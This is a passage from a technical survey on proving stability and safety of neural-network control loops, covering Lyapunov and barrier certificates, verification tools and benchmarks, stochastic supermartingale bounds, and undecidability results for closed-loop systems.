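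Yang and colleagues instead let the claimed set extend to the edges of the box. For every state x in the box, they require that either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V decreases and the next state is in the box. The set of states in the box with V < ρ is then invariant. In the rotation example, this set can be a disc of radius 1.11, cut off at the edges of the box, that covers 90% of the box.

The new condition also made training easier, because V no longer has to decrease at states outside the claimed set. For a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the older approach required V to decrease throughout the box, and gradient search always found states where it didn't. Training and verification succeeded with the new condition.

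Yarbrough and colleagues treat the whole box as certified and say it is typically much larger than the regions of attraction that other tools certify. This comparison is misleading for their pendulum and robot arm, because trajectories can leave the box. It is fair for their epidemic model, whose variables are infection levels that the dynamics keep between 0 and 1, so the whole box is a region of attraction.

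### The hole around the target

D is zero at the target, so no verifier can find a negative upper bound on D over a box that contains the target. In the running example, interval arithmetic on the box from 0 to b gives an upper bound of 0.04b², which is positive however small b is. Verifiers therefore leave out a small ball around the target or allow a small tolerance.

Yarbrough and colleagues exclude all states whose coordinates are below 10⁻⁶ in size. They report that two tools based on satisfiability solvers exclude states within radii of about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻². In an example by Li and colleagues, the condition is V(x⁺) − 0.9V(x) < 10⁻⁶. If a trajectory stays in the verified region, applying this inequality repeatedly shows that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵ or less. For V(x) = x², this means the state ends up within about 0.003 of the target.

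A proof that excludes a small region around the target shows that trajectories reach that region, but not that they converge to the target. Suppose the running policy has an error of 0.02 in its output, so that the state settles at 0.025 and the target, 0, is not an equilibrium. V(x) = x² still decreases for every |x| from 0.1 to 0.97, so a verifier that excludes |x| < 0.1 would not detect the problem.

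The state might also leave the hole again. If the closed loop keeps the target fixed and has Lipschitz constant L ≥ 1, one step from a hole of radius r ends within Lr of the target. V then decreases until the state is back in the hole. Ledesma Martin and Pauli construct V with two-sided bounds, so the state stays within (ν/μ)Lr of the target in the meantime, provided that all states within this distance lie in the verified region. For r = 0.001, L = 2 and ν/μ = 10, this distance is 0.02. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore describe the result of such a proof as practical stability. Yarbrough and colleagues call theirs asymptotic stability, although the numerical check omits the hole.

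A separate analysis near the target can close the gap. In the running example, the closed loop is exactly x⁺ = 0.2x for |x| up to 5/9, which covers any small hole. If the loop were x⁺ = 0.2x + x², the new distance from the target would be at most (0.2 + |x|)|x|, which is smaller than |x| whenever 0 < |x| < 0.8. With more state variables, the designer can use a quadratic Lyapunov function for the linear approximation and bound the approximation error. The hole must lie inside a sublevel set on which this function decreases.

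The same idea works for the functions in *Hyperlyve*, which are linear on each of finitely many cones around the target. If V decreases along every edge of a cone under the linear approximation of the dynamics, it decreases throughout the cone. A bound on the approximation error then gives a radius within which V also decreases under the true dynamics.

### Barrier functions can have a margin everywhere

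Training a barrier function follows the same pattern, with penalties for violating its three conditions. A barrier function can be easier to verify than a Lyapunov function because all three conditions can hold with a positive margin.

In the running example, let h(x) = 0.9 − |x|. The condition to prove is h(x⁺) ≥ 0.5h(x) wherever h is non-negative, which is the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. On this interval, the margin h(x⁺) − 0.5h(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1.5. The margin is at least 0.37 at each of the five states −0.72, −0.36, 0, 0.36 and 0.72. Every other state in the interval is within 0.18 of one of them, so the margin can fall by at most 1.5 × 0.18 = 0.27 and stays positive. The condition therefore holds, and h stays non-negative from every start in the interval. Since h is negative wherever |x| exceeds 1.5, the state never gets there, so the five evaluations and the Lipschitz constant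 prove safety for all time.

The larger function h(x) = 1 − |x| is also a valid barrier function, but its margin is zero at ±1, where a numerical check would fail. It is therefore worth giving up the outer tenth of the interval on each side. Similarly, V decreases with a positive margin on a ring between two of its sublevel sets if the ring avoids both the target and the edge of the region of attraction.

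For a control barrier function, the verifier has to consider the best admissible action at every state. This is easy if the dynamics have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u with a single action |u| ≤ ū. The best action is then one of the two extremes, and the condition becomes

∇h(x)·f(x) + ū|∇h(x)·g(x)| ≥ −α(h(x)).

If h is a neural network, this inequality contains the network's gradient. Vertovec and colleagues extended linear bound propagation to compute bounds on such gradients.

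### Verification methods and the structure they need

Sum-of-squares programming, which Korda uses for loops with neural networks, can find a Lyapunov function as well as check one. It relies on the fact that a polynomial is never negative if it is a sum of squares of other polynomials. To prove an inequality only where certain constraint functions are non-negative, the solver may also add products of these functions, multiplied by sums of squares. On the piece from 5/9 to 1 in the running example, the decrease of V is

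−D(x) = 3(x − 5/9)(1 − x) + (2/3)(1 − x).

Both terms are non-negative on this piece, and anyone can check the identity by multiplying it out. The solver finds such identities by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. It can also treat the coefficients of V as unknowns.

ReLU networks fit into this framework because y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Korda's condition that V drop by at least |x|² at each step also avoids strict inequalities. V(x) = 5x² satisfies it for |x| up to 0.9, but the coefficient of x² needed to satisfy it grows without limit as |x| approaches 1.

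The problem grows quickly. If each neuron has its own variable, 4 state variables and 50 neurons give 1,540 products of degree at most two, and the solver's matrix has that many rows. The functions must also be polynomials, or at least have a polynomial description. The system with the trajectory that reaches 8,100 has no polynomial Lyapunov function that is valid everywhere. For this system, Yarbrough and colleagues trained and verified a network with 16 hidden neurons on the box in about 8 seconds.

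Satisfiability solvers such as dReal accept sines and other nonlinear functions directly. They search for a state that violates the conditions and discard parts of the region that cannot contain one. Yang and colleagues report that these solvers perform poorly when the formula combines a policy, the dynamics and a neural V, and that methods based on them produced only simple controllers.

Mixed-integer programs represent a ReLU neuron exactly, with a variable a that is 0 when the neuron is inactive and 1 when it is active. If its input z lies between l < 0 and b > 0, its output y satisfies

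z = y − s, 0 ≤ y ≤ ba, 0 ≤ s ≤ −l(1 − a).

When a = 1, s is 0 and y equals z, and when a = 0, y is 0 and z is negative or zero. If the dynamics are not piecewise linear, the verifier must enclose them between linear bounds. Ledesma Martin and Pauli divide the region into cells, compute such bounds for each cell and use the solver to maximise D there. A negative maximum proves the decrease in that cell. If V contains squared terms, the problem becomes a quadratic program, which usually takes longer to solve.

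Bound propagation with branch-and-bound works on any function built from operations for which the tool has linear bounds. V, the policy and the dynamics become one large function, and the tool bounds D box by box.

*Hyperlyve* takes a different approach that requires V to be a ReLU network and the dynamics to be continuously differentiable. It first lists all the regions on which V is linear. On each region, the program has to check positivity only at the corners. The gradient of V there is a constant vector g, so the decrease condition is g·f(x) < 0, and the program has to bound only the dynamics f, which include the policy. Listing the regions can be a large task. For one network with 8 inputs and two layers of 256 neurons, the program listed 6.4 million regions in under 16 minutes.

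| Method | Networks and dynamics it accepts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-squares programs | functions with a polynomial description | matrix size grows quickly with variables and neurons |
| Satisfiability solvers | general nonlinear functions | complex formulas with large networks |
| Mixed-integer programs | ReLU networks; dynamics within linear bounds | number of neurons that can switch |
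| Bound propagation with splitting | any supported operations | number of boxes in higher dimensions |
| Listing linear regions | V as a ReLU network; differentiable dynamics | number of regions |

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether a ReLU network is positive everywhere except at the target is co-NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to confirm, but no method can rule out counterexamples quickly for every network unless P = NP. Yarbrough and colleagues also show that checking whether a candidate Lyapunov function decreases along trajectories is hard even when the dynamics are quadratic.

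### Systems verified so far

Among the earlier methods that Yang and colleagues compare, the largest system with a verified neural Lyapunov function was a cart-pole with four state variables. The table shows their results and some from *Hyperlyve*. The times are for verifying the final function, and the sublevel sets may be cut off at the edges of a box.

| System | Variables | Verified set | Time | Source |
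|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | sublevel set | 33 s | Yang and colleagues |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | sublevel set | 94 s | Yang and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | sublevel set | 1.1 h | Yang and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | sublevel set | 8.9 h | Yang and colleagues |
| Pendulum | 2 | box | 6.5 s | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Two-joint arm | 4 | box, ±π/8 in each variable | 143 s | Yarbrough and colleagues |
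| Epidemic model, no controller | 10 | box | 3.3 s | Yarbrough and colleagues |

In the two cases with incomplete measurements, a second network estimates the state, and the policy uses that estimate. The estimation errors count as additional variables, which doubles the total. The lidar quadrotor, for example, has four physical state variables and four errors.

The largest verified loop with a learned policy in these results has eight variables. The epidemic model has ten, but it has no policy, and its V has only 107 linear regions. Training and verification took 77 seconds for the epidemic model and 53 minutes for the arm, whose policy has four layers of 64 neurons. The times in the two studies are not directly comparable because the systems and hardware differ. When Yarbrough and colleagues ran three tools on the same valid functions, *Hyperlyve* was faster than α,β-CROWN every time and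 faster than Vibecheck on every system except the Lorenz system, where it took 11.7 seconds and Vibecheck took 8.4. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both ran out of time after an hour on the final function for the arm and on the epidemic models with seven or more variables.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested their method on a pendulum and on a vehicle that follows a path. They first verify a box, then enlarge it in steps and verify only the added ring each time. This can extend the region of attraction without retraining.

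These dimensions are small compared with the 12 variables of the quadrotor that reachability tools verified for five seconds. Reachability tools need to cover only the states reachable from a small starting set, while a Lyapunov proof has to cover the whole region of attraction.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares tools more directly, on 80 Lyapunov problems for a planar quadrotor. Each problem covers a randomly chosen ring-shaped region where V lies between two values. The networks were trained on verified bounds. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 problems, proving the condition in 68 and finding a counterexample in 12. No other tool proved the condition in any problem, although NNV found nine counterexamples and PyRAT found eight. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool with any results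 on this benchmark, and it also solved all 80 problems.

The benchmark keeps the problems simple by replacing the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network that approximates them, so the proofs apply only to that network.

A second benchmark contains neural safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. Tools must determine whether each certificate excludes the constraint violations and whether the set it describes is invariant. Three tools solved all 12 problems in 2026, compared with one the year before. Six of the 12 certificates were valid.

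### Errors in the verifiers

A proof by a program can be wrong if the program has errors. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and CORA gave one such answer each, NeuralSAT gave 94, and Agate, an early prototype, gave 955. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier verification of an aircraft model with six state variables had skipped parts of the box. The corrected program could not verify the model.

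Rounding also causes errors because the proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers use a limited number of digits. The organisers therefore ran every reported counterexample through a fixed reference program and put those that violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ in a separate category. Proofs are harder to check this way because there is no single state to test. Ladner and colleagues say that a longer-term goal is to require tools to output their proofs.

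## What can be proved when disturbances are random

Gaussian (normal) noise has no upper limit, so no policy can keep a system with such noise in a bounded constraint set forever.

Suppose that w in x⁺ = 2x + u + w is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the controller can't measure w before it acts. The next state is least likely to fall outside ±1.5 when 2x + u = 0, and even then the probability is p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁵¹. The chance of N safe steps in a row is therefore at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which tends to 0 as N grows, so a violation is certain eventually. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about any system of the form x⁺ = g(x) + w with Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set.

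The eventual violation may take a very long time to occur. At a probability of 7 × 10⁻⁵¹ per step, no machine will run long enough for it to matter, though real noise probably doesn't follow the Gaussian formula that far into the tail. At 1 in 10,000 per step, a controller that acts 50 times a second has a 63% chance of a violation within 200 seconds (10,000 steps).

Safety for all time is possible if the noise has a known bound, as in the earlier example with |w| ≤ 0.1. Without a bound, one can usually prove only a probability of staying safe for a limited period, such as a fixed number of steps or the time until a task is finished.

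### The probability of ever reaching a high value

A supermartingale certificate is a function V that is never negative and whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next:

V(x) ≥ 0 and E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x).

Unlike a Lyapunov function, V may rise along individual trajectories, as long as it doesn't rise on average. For every λ > 0, it satisfies

P(V(x_k) ≥ λ for some k ≥ 0) ≤ V(x₀)/λ.

This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. To prove it, suppose each run stops as soon as V reaches λ. Stopping early can't raise the expected value of V above V(x₀). After N steps, V is at least λ in the runs that have stopped and at least 0 in the others, so its expected value is at least λ times the probability of having stopped. That probability is therefore at most V(x₀)/λ, however large N is. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 10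 chance of ever reaching £10.

If V is at least 1 at every unsafe state, V(x₀) is an upper bound on the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe. With Gaussian noise and a bounded constraint set, this bound can never be below 1, because a violation is certain. For a finite horizon, a designer can instead let the expected value grow by up to c per step. Cao and colleagues call such functions c-martingales. If E[V(x⁺)] ≤ V(x) + c, then

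P(V(x_k) ≥ λ for some k ≤ N) ≤ (V(x₀) + cN)/λ.

This follows from Ville's inequality, applied to V(x_k) + c(N − k). The second term falls by c at each step, which cancels the permitted growth of the first.

### How loose the bound can be

Near the target, the running example with noise is x⁺ = 0.2x + w. Let w again be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, let the state start at 0, and take V(x) = x². Then

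E[V(x⁺)] = 0.04x² + 0.01,

so V grows by at most c = 0.01 per step on average. The distance |x| reaches 0.5 when V reaches 0.25. Over five steps, the bound on the probability of leaving |x| ≤ 0.5 is therefore 5 × 0.01/0.25, or 20%.

The true probability is below 0.0005%. The state has a standard deviation of 0.1 after one step and about 0.102 after later ones, so 0.5 is almost five standard deviations away. Adding the probabilities for the five steps gives 0.00044%.

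The bound is so loose because the expected value of x² depends on the noise only through its variance. Suppose w were 0 in 96% of steps and +0.5 or −0.5 in 2% each. Its standard deviation would still be 0.1, but |x| would reach 0.5 within five steps with probability 18.5%. No bound that depends only on the variance could therefore be much below 20%.

A function that rises more steeply takes advantage of large Gaussian disturbances being extremely rare. The table compares three certificates for the same five steps.

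| Certificate V | Largest growth c per step | V at \|x\| = 0.5 | Bound for five steps | Steps until the bound reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 20% | 25 |
| x⁴ | 0.0003 | 0.0625 | 2.4% | 207 |
| exp(40x²) − 1 | 1.24 | 22,025 | 0.028% | about 17,800 |

The last bound is still about 60 times the true probability, which reaches 63% only after about a million steps. The best certificate is the true probability as a function of the state and the number of steps left. It satisfies the supermartingale condition with equality, so the bound is exact. Computing it exactly means solving the original problem, but a neural network or a high-degree polynomial can approximate it.

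### Reaching a target before leaving the safe set

Many tasks require safety only until they are finished. A delivery drone, for example, has to avoid obstacles until it arrives. The reach-avoid probability is the probability that the state reaches a target set and stays in the safe set until then. It can be high even if the system is certain to leave the safe set eventually.

Cao and colleagues describe a certificate for this property that dates from 2023, the additive reach-avoid supermartingale. To prove a reach-avoid probability of at least p, V must be

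- non-negative everywhere,
- at most 1 at every starting state,
- at least 1/(1 − p) outside the safe set, and
- expected to fall by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every state outside the target where V ≤ 1/(1 − p).

V can't fall by ε forever without becoming negative, so a run must either reach the target or have V climb to 1/(1 − p). By Ville's inequality, the probability that V climbs that high is at most 1 − p.

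In the running example with Gaussian noise, let the safe set be |x| ≤ 1.5, the target |x| ≤ 0.2 and the starting states |x| ≤ 0.5. The function V(x) = 4x² is at most 1 at the start, and its expected value falls by at least 0.038 wherever |x| is between 0.2 and 0.99. Since V(0.99) is 3.92, the certified probability of success is 1 − 1/3.92, or about 74%. Almost every run succeeds, so this simple certificate is again loose.

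The 2023 certificates also require a set that the state can never leave, whatever the disturbance. In this example, the whole real line is such a set. But a neural certificate usually covers only a bounded region, and Gaussian noise can push the state out of any bounded region. Cao and colleagues point out that the proof then fails unless V is also high outside the region.

A different condition avoids this requirement. It uses a bounded function h and a factor λ below 1, such that h is at least p at the starting states, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside the safe set, and elsewhere

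h(x) ≤ λE[h(x⁺)].

Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that h(x₀) is at most the reach-avoid probability. Runs that reach the target contribute at most 1, runs that leave the safe set contribute at most 0, and the contribution of runs that do neither shrinks to zero as λᵏ does. Without the factor λ, a system that never moves would satisfy the condition with h = 1 throughout the safe set, even though it never reaches the target. The factor also limits the probability that a certificate can prove. With λ = 0.9999 and a target 1,000 steps away, the limit is about 90%.

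Cao and colleagues tested several conditions on a system with two state variables. The table shows whether they could train neural certificates for a reach-avoid probability of 80% within ten rounds of training and checking. The networks had two hidden layers of four or eight neurons.

| Condition | Main requirement | Four neurons | Eight neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety for all time plus a function that falls until the target | positive probability of never leaving the safe set | failed | failed |
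| Additive reach-avoid supermartingale | a set that no disturbance can leave | failed | succeeded |
| Multiplicative version, in which V falls by a fixed fraction | the same | failed | succeeded |
| Discounted function h | a factor λ below 1 | succeeded | succeeded |
| Two coupled functions | the second function must be bounded | succeeded | succeeded |

The true probability in this test is 100%, because the noise is small and bounded and every trajectory reaches the target within two steps. The failures therefore reflect how hard the certificates are to find and check. The condition in the first row requires a function whose expected value never rises anywhere in the safe set. It probably failed because the verifier checks inequalities on a grid and needs them to hold with a margin. There can be no margin at the state where the function is lowest, because the expected next value can't be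 lower.

For polynomial systems, semidefinite programming did better than neural networks. In one example with strong noise, polynomials of degree 8, 10 and 16 proved probabilities of 15%, 50% and 65% under the discounted condition, while training produced no valid neural certificate.

The discounted and coupled conditions also have the theoretical advantage that functions satisfying them always exist if the true probability from a single starting state is above p. Cao and colleagues leave open whether one discounted function can always work for a whole set of starting states.

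### Reaching a region and staying there

Stability under random disturbances is a stronger claim than reaching the target, because the state must also stay near it. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) calls a region almost-surely asymptotically stable if, from every starting state, the distance from the state to the region tends to zero with probability one. The paper's certificate proves that the state eventually enters the region and stays there.

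A ranking supermartingale is a non-negative function V whose expected value falls by at least ε at every state outside the region. It proves that the state reaches the region with probability one, but not that it stays there. In 2022, Lechner and colleagues trained neural networks as ranking supermartingales and assumed that the state can't leave the region once inside. This is a strong assumption for a pendulum that small disturbances can push away from upright.

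Ansaripour and colleagues remove it by also requiring a decrease in part of the region. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of V and Δ the longest distance the state can move in one step. For some positive M and δ, the new conditions are that

- the expected value of V falls by at least ε wherever V ≥ M, and
- V is at least M + LΔ + δ outside the region.

The state reaches the inner set V ≤ M with probability one. When it leaves this set, V is at most M + LΔ after the first step outside. To leave the whole region, V would have to climb to M + LΔ + δ against its expected decrease, which by Ville's inequality happens with probability at most

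q = (M + LΔ)/(M + LΔ + δ).

After any such departure, the state returns to the inner set with probability one. The probability of N departures is therefore at most qᴺ, and the probability of infinitely many is zero. For example, with M = 1, LΔ = 3 and δ = 1, q is 0.8 and the chance of 20 departures is at most about 1%. The argument requires a finite Δ, so it does not apply to Gaussian noise.

The method trained a policy and a certificate together in 61 minutes for a linear system and 44 minutes for a pendulum. Both systems had two state variables and bounded noise, and each network had two hidden layers of 128 neurons. However, the regions shown to be stable were very large. The pendulum's region was the whole allowed range of angles and velocities except two narrow strips that make up 1.7% of the area, so its stability does not mean that the pendulum balances upright. Ansaripour and colleagues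 also plot a more informative result, the subsets in which the certificates show that the two systems eventually stay.

### Certificates in continuous time

In continuous time, the standard model is a stochastic differential equation,

dx = f(x, u)dt + g(x)dW,

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over a time t is Gaussian with variance t. The supermartingale condition now concerns the expected rate of change of V, which for a single state variable is

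fV′ + ½g²V″.

The second term is there because noise spreads the state out, which raises the average of V wherever V curves upwards.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) trained neural reach-avoid certificates for systems with random disturbances. They compute the training loss from verified bounds, as in the deterministic case, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. To certify a reach-avoid probability of 95%, the certificate V must be at least 20 at the unsafe states and at most 1 at the start.

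Geometric Brownian motion is a benchmark that can have any number of state variables. The program certified 95% for it with up to five variables, taking 14 seconds with two, 71 minutes with four and 32 hours with five. A 2025 method by Neustroev and colleagues ran out of memory with three.

Kong and colleagues also trained policies together with their certificates. Their largest systems had three state variables. One was a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which had to move from near-hover to forward flight, and training for it took 23 hours. The certified probability of success was 95% for each policy, and every simulated run succeeded.

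For ten dimensions, they checked the conditions only at random samples. With a million samples, the method guarantees with very high confidence that the conditions fail on at most 0.013% of the sampled volume. The resulting reach-avoid probability of more than 99.999% applies only if the conditions hold everywhere in that volume. If the samples are uniform over a ten-dimensional box, a region with 0.013% of the box's volume can still span 41% of its width in every dimension.

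A failed search for a certificate is easier to interpret if a certificate must exist whenever the claim is true. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that a polynomial certificate exists if the true probability is strictly above the threshold at every starting state. It also proves that, for polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares programs of increasing degree eventually find one. The proof assumes that the safe set is bounded with smooth boundaries and that noise acts in every direction of the state space. Many mechanical systems don't meet the noise assumption, because random forces change the velocity directly but the position only through the velocity.

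### A safety theorem that Brownian motion refuted

In a deterministic system, the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −h keeps h positive. In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Clark (2020) replaced ḣ with the expected rate of change of h and stated a theorem that any controller satisfying the new condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability one. The result was attractive because the condition does not require unlimited control effort near the boundary.

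*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves the theorem with a counterexample, Brownian motion without control. Let the safe set be x ≥ 0 and let h(x) = x. The expected rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −h throughout the safe set, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion that starts at 1 becomes negative within one unit of time with probability 32%, and within 100 units with probability 92%.

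The error was in an induction over time. Clark's proof divides time at the moments when h crosses a fixed level and proves an inequality on one interval after another. These intervals cover all time only if the crossing times go to infinity. But Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after first reaching it, so all the crossing times after the start coincide and the induction never gets past that moment.

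Five later works listed by So and colleagues, who include Clark, had relied on the guarantee. Clark had tested the condition in simulation on a collision-avoidance problem with several agents and reported that the agents stayed safe, so the test had not exposed the mistake.

The condition supports a weaker claim for a finite time. If h is at most H, the system stays safe up to time t with probability at least e^{−t}h(x₀)/H, because eᵗh doesn't fall on average before the state leaves the safe set.

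Clark's paper also contains a theorem about the reciprocal B = 1/h, which becomes infinite at the boundary. Clark's proof uses the same induction, but So and colleagues proved the theorem another way. The bound for c-martingales makes the theorem plausible. If the expected growth rate of B is at most c, the probability that B reaches K by time t is at most (B(x₀) + ct)/K. The state can leave the safe set by time t only if B exceeds every K, which has probability zero because the bound goes to zero as K grows.

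Rewriting this condition in terms of h gives a corrected version of the false theorem. Let m be the expected rate of change of h and s the strength of the noise in h. The controller must ensure that

m − s²/h ≥ −h²α(h),

where α is increasing and α(0) = 0. For Brownian motion with a control, dx = u dt + dW, this requires a push of about 1/x near the boundary, which is 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 1,000 at 0.001. No real actuator can provide this all the way to the boundary, so the corrected theorem applies in practice only where the noise fades out near the boundary.

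An unlimited push must also grow fast enough as the state nears the boundary. With a push of 1/√x, the state still reaches the boundary with positive probability, as So and colleagues show. A push of 1/(2x) is enough to prevent this.

### Value functions as supermartingale certificates

Finding a certificate usually takes a separate search after the policy has been trained. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, May 2026) proves that with a suitable reward, the policy's own value function provides one. The result covers requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always avoid the holes and visit a and b again and again". A program translates the requirement into a small automaton that tracks progress, and adds the automaton's state to the system's state.

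The requirement then consists of one or more pairs of sets (A, B). For each pair, a trajectory that visits A infinitely often must also visit B infinitely often. If B is empty, the trajectory can visit A only finitely often, so it must eventually stay outside A, as in stochastic stability. The certificate is a non-negative function W whose expected value falls by at least ε at states in A but not B, may rise at states in B, and doesn't rise at states outside both sets.

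The simpler of two reward designs gives a reward of 1 at each step in B, or in a set from which the trajectory will never visit A or B again, and 0 elsewhere. The certificate is

W(x) = 1/(1 − γ) − V(x),

where V is the value function. W is never negative, because 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total reward. Where the reward is 0, the Bellman equation is V(x) = γE[V(x⁺)], so the expected value of V rises at the next step and that of W falls. Discounting can stop a value function from being a Lyapunov function when every step has a cost, but here it causes the required decrease.

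One of the paper's examples is x⁺ = 0.5x + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1 and a start at x = 100. The state must settle between −1 and 1 without ever falling below −1. It enters that range after exactly seven steps, and the reward is 1 at every step from then on. With γ = 0.99, V is 93.2 at the start and 100 on arrival, so W falls from 6.8 to 0, with a drop of 0.94 in the first step.

The theorem assumes that the policy already meets the requirement with probability one, that an invariant set contains the starting states, and that the expected time to reach the rewarded states from A has an upper bound. The designer must also know the set from which trajectories never return to A or B, which is usually unrealistic unless the requirement is only to visit some target repeatedly. The second reward design doesn't require knowing this set. It rewards B and penalises the rest of A, but it discounts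 only at those states, which standard training methods don't do.

If a program checks W directly, these assumptions don't need separate proofs. A function that satisfies the certificate conditions on an invariant set is valid however it was found, so the theorem is mainly useful for deciding where to look for one.

Abate and colleagues tested the idea on a 20 × 20 grid where a robot moves in the intended direction with probability two thirds and slips sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, they took a policy that meets the requirement with probability one and another that doesn't, and computed the exact value functions of both. The check accepted all eight good policies and rejected all eight bad ones, whose success probabilities ranged from 2% to 83%. PRISM, an established tool for finite systems, confirmed the results.

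PRISM can already verify systems of this size, so the method's practical value depends on how well it works for continuous systems, which Abate and colleagues have not tested. In those systems, a neural network would only approximate the value function, and they have not worked out how its errors affect the certificate or how to correct them. The certificate also can't prove that a policy succeeds with a probability below 1, such as 83%. For reach-avoid tasks, the discounted condition, one of those Cao and colleagues compare, can prove this. Its function h can be a value function with a single reward of 1 for reaching the target safely.

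## Questions that no algorithm can decide

Verification tools often return "unknown". Faster computers and tighter bounds make this answer less common but can't eliminate it, because some questions about closed loops are undecidable. A question is decidable if a single program answers it correctly, in finite time, for every instance. The standard example of an undecidable question is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Suppose a program H could answer it. We could then write a program D that reads a program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when given its own code. If p stops, D runs forever; otherwise, D stops. Given its own code, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

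Most other undecidability proofs are reductions. For stability, a reduction turns every program into a closed loop that is stable exactly when the program halts, or exactly when it doesn't. An algorithm that could decide stability would then solve the halting problem.

### Stability with a ReLU policy

Korda proved that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for every linear system x⁺ = Ax + Bu with a ReLU network as its policy. The matrix entries, weights and biases are all rational numbers, so each instance can be given to a program as a finite input.

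The proof builds on a 2001 theorem by Blondel, Bournez and colleagues about saturated linear systems,

x⁺ = sat(Dx),

where D is a square matrix and sat clips every coordinate to the interval from −1 to 1. With one state variable, the target is globally asymptotically stable exactly when |D| < 1. With many variables, the clipped coordinates can interact in ways that imitate a computer program, and the question becomes undecidable.

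Korda then applies the identity that turned the running example's policy into a network. If 1 stands for a vector of ones,

sat(Dx) = ReLU(Dx + 1) − ReLU(Dx − 1) − 1.

For n state variables, this is a network with one hidden layer of 2n neurons. Setting A = 0 and B to the identity matrix makes the next state equal to the network's output, so the closed loop is x⁺ = sat(Dx). An algorithm that decided stability for all linear systems with ReLU policies would therefore decide it for all saturated systems, which is impossible.

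Blondel and colleagues also proved undecidability for continuous piecewise affine maps in three dimensions, so three state variables are enough. A ReLU network can compute these maps because each coordinate is a difference between two maxima of affine functions, and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

Classical controllers have the same limit. *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) shows that no algorithm can decide in general whether a linear system under model predictive control is globally asymptotically stable. It considers the system x⁺ = 2Ax + u with a controller that plans one step ahead, minimising |u|² + |x⁺|² while keeping every coordinate of x⁺ between −1 and 1. Since u = x⁺ − 2Ax, this sum equals 2|x⁺ − Ax|² + 2|Ax|², so the best next state is the allowed point closest to Ax. The closed loop is therefore x⁺ = sat(Ax), where sat clips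 each coordinate to between −1 and 1. Restricting the question to a bounded region does not make it decidable, because the state stays in the box from −1 to 1 after the first step.

### Safety and two-counter machines

In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that no algorithm can decide whether a closed loop ever reaches a given set of states. If those states are the unsafe ones, then no algorithm can decide whether the system stays safe forever. The problem is undecidable even when the dynamics are trivial (x⁺ = u), there is only one starting state, and the controller is a ReLU network with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

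The proof makes the loop simulate a two-counter machine, which is a program with numbered lines and two counters, c₀ and c₁, that hold non-negative whole numbers. A line can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it (unless it is 0), jump to another line if a counter is 0, or stop. The halting problem is undecidable even for these simple machines.

The state of the loop consists of the current line number p and the two counters, and the network computes one step of the program. It first has to detect which line is active. For whole numbers,

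a = ReLU(1 − ReLU(p − ℓ) − ReLU(ℓ − p))

is 1 if p = ℓ and 0 otherwise. The instruction on line ℓ can then take one of these forms:

- To add 1 to c₀, the network outputs c₀ + a and moves to line p + a.
- To subtract 1, it outputs ReLU(c₀ − a) and moves to line p + a.
- To jump to line m if c₀ = 0, it computes z = ReLU(a − c₀), which is 1 only if line ℓ is active and c₀ is 0. The next line is p + a + (m − ℓ − 1)z.

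The network calculates the changes for all lines in parallel and adds them to the state, but only the active line contributes. If the unsafe states are those in which p is the number of the stop line, the loop that starts at (0, 0, 0) is unsafe exactly when the program stops.

A longer program needs wider layers but no more inputs, outputs or layers. Schilling and Zimmermann also show that one hidden layer is enough if the number of inputs and outputs can grow.

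### Polynomial systems

In 1976 Vladimir Arnold asked if an algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium is stable when the dynamics are polynomials with rational coefficients. He conjectured that no such algorithm exists for sufficiently high degree and dimension. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, 2026) proves the conjecture for Lyapunov stability. Korda obtained the proof using the AI models ChatGPT 6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The question is undecidable with five state variables, and the cases of three and four are open.

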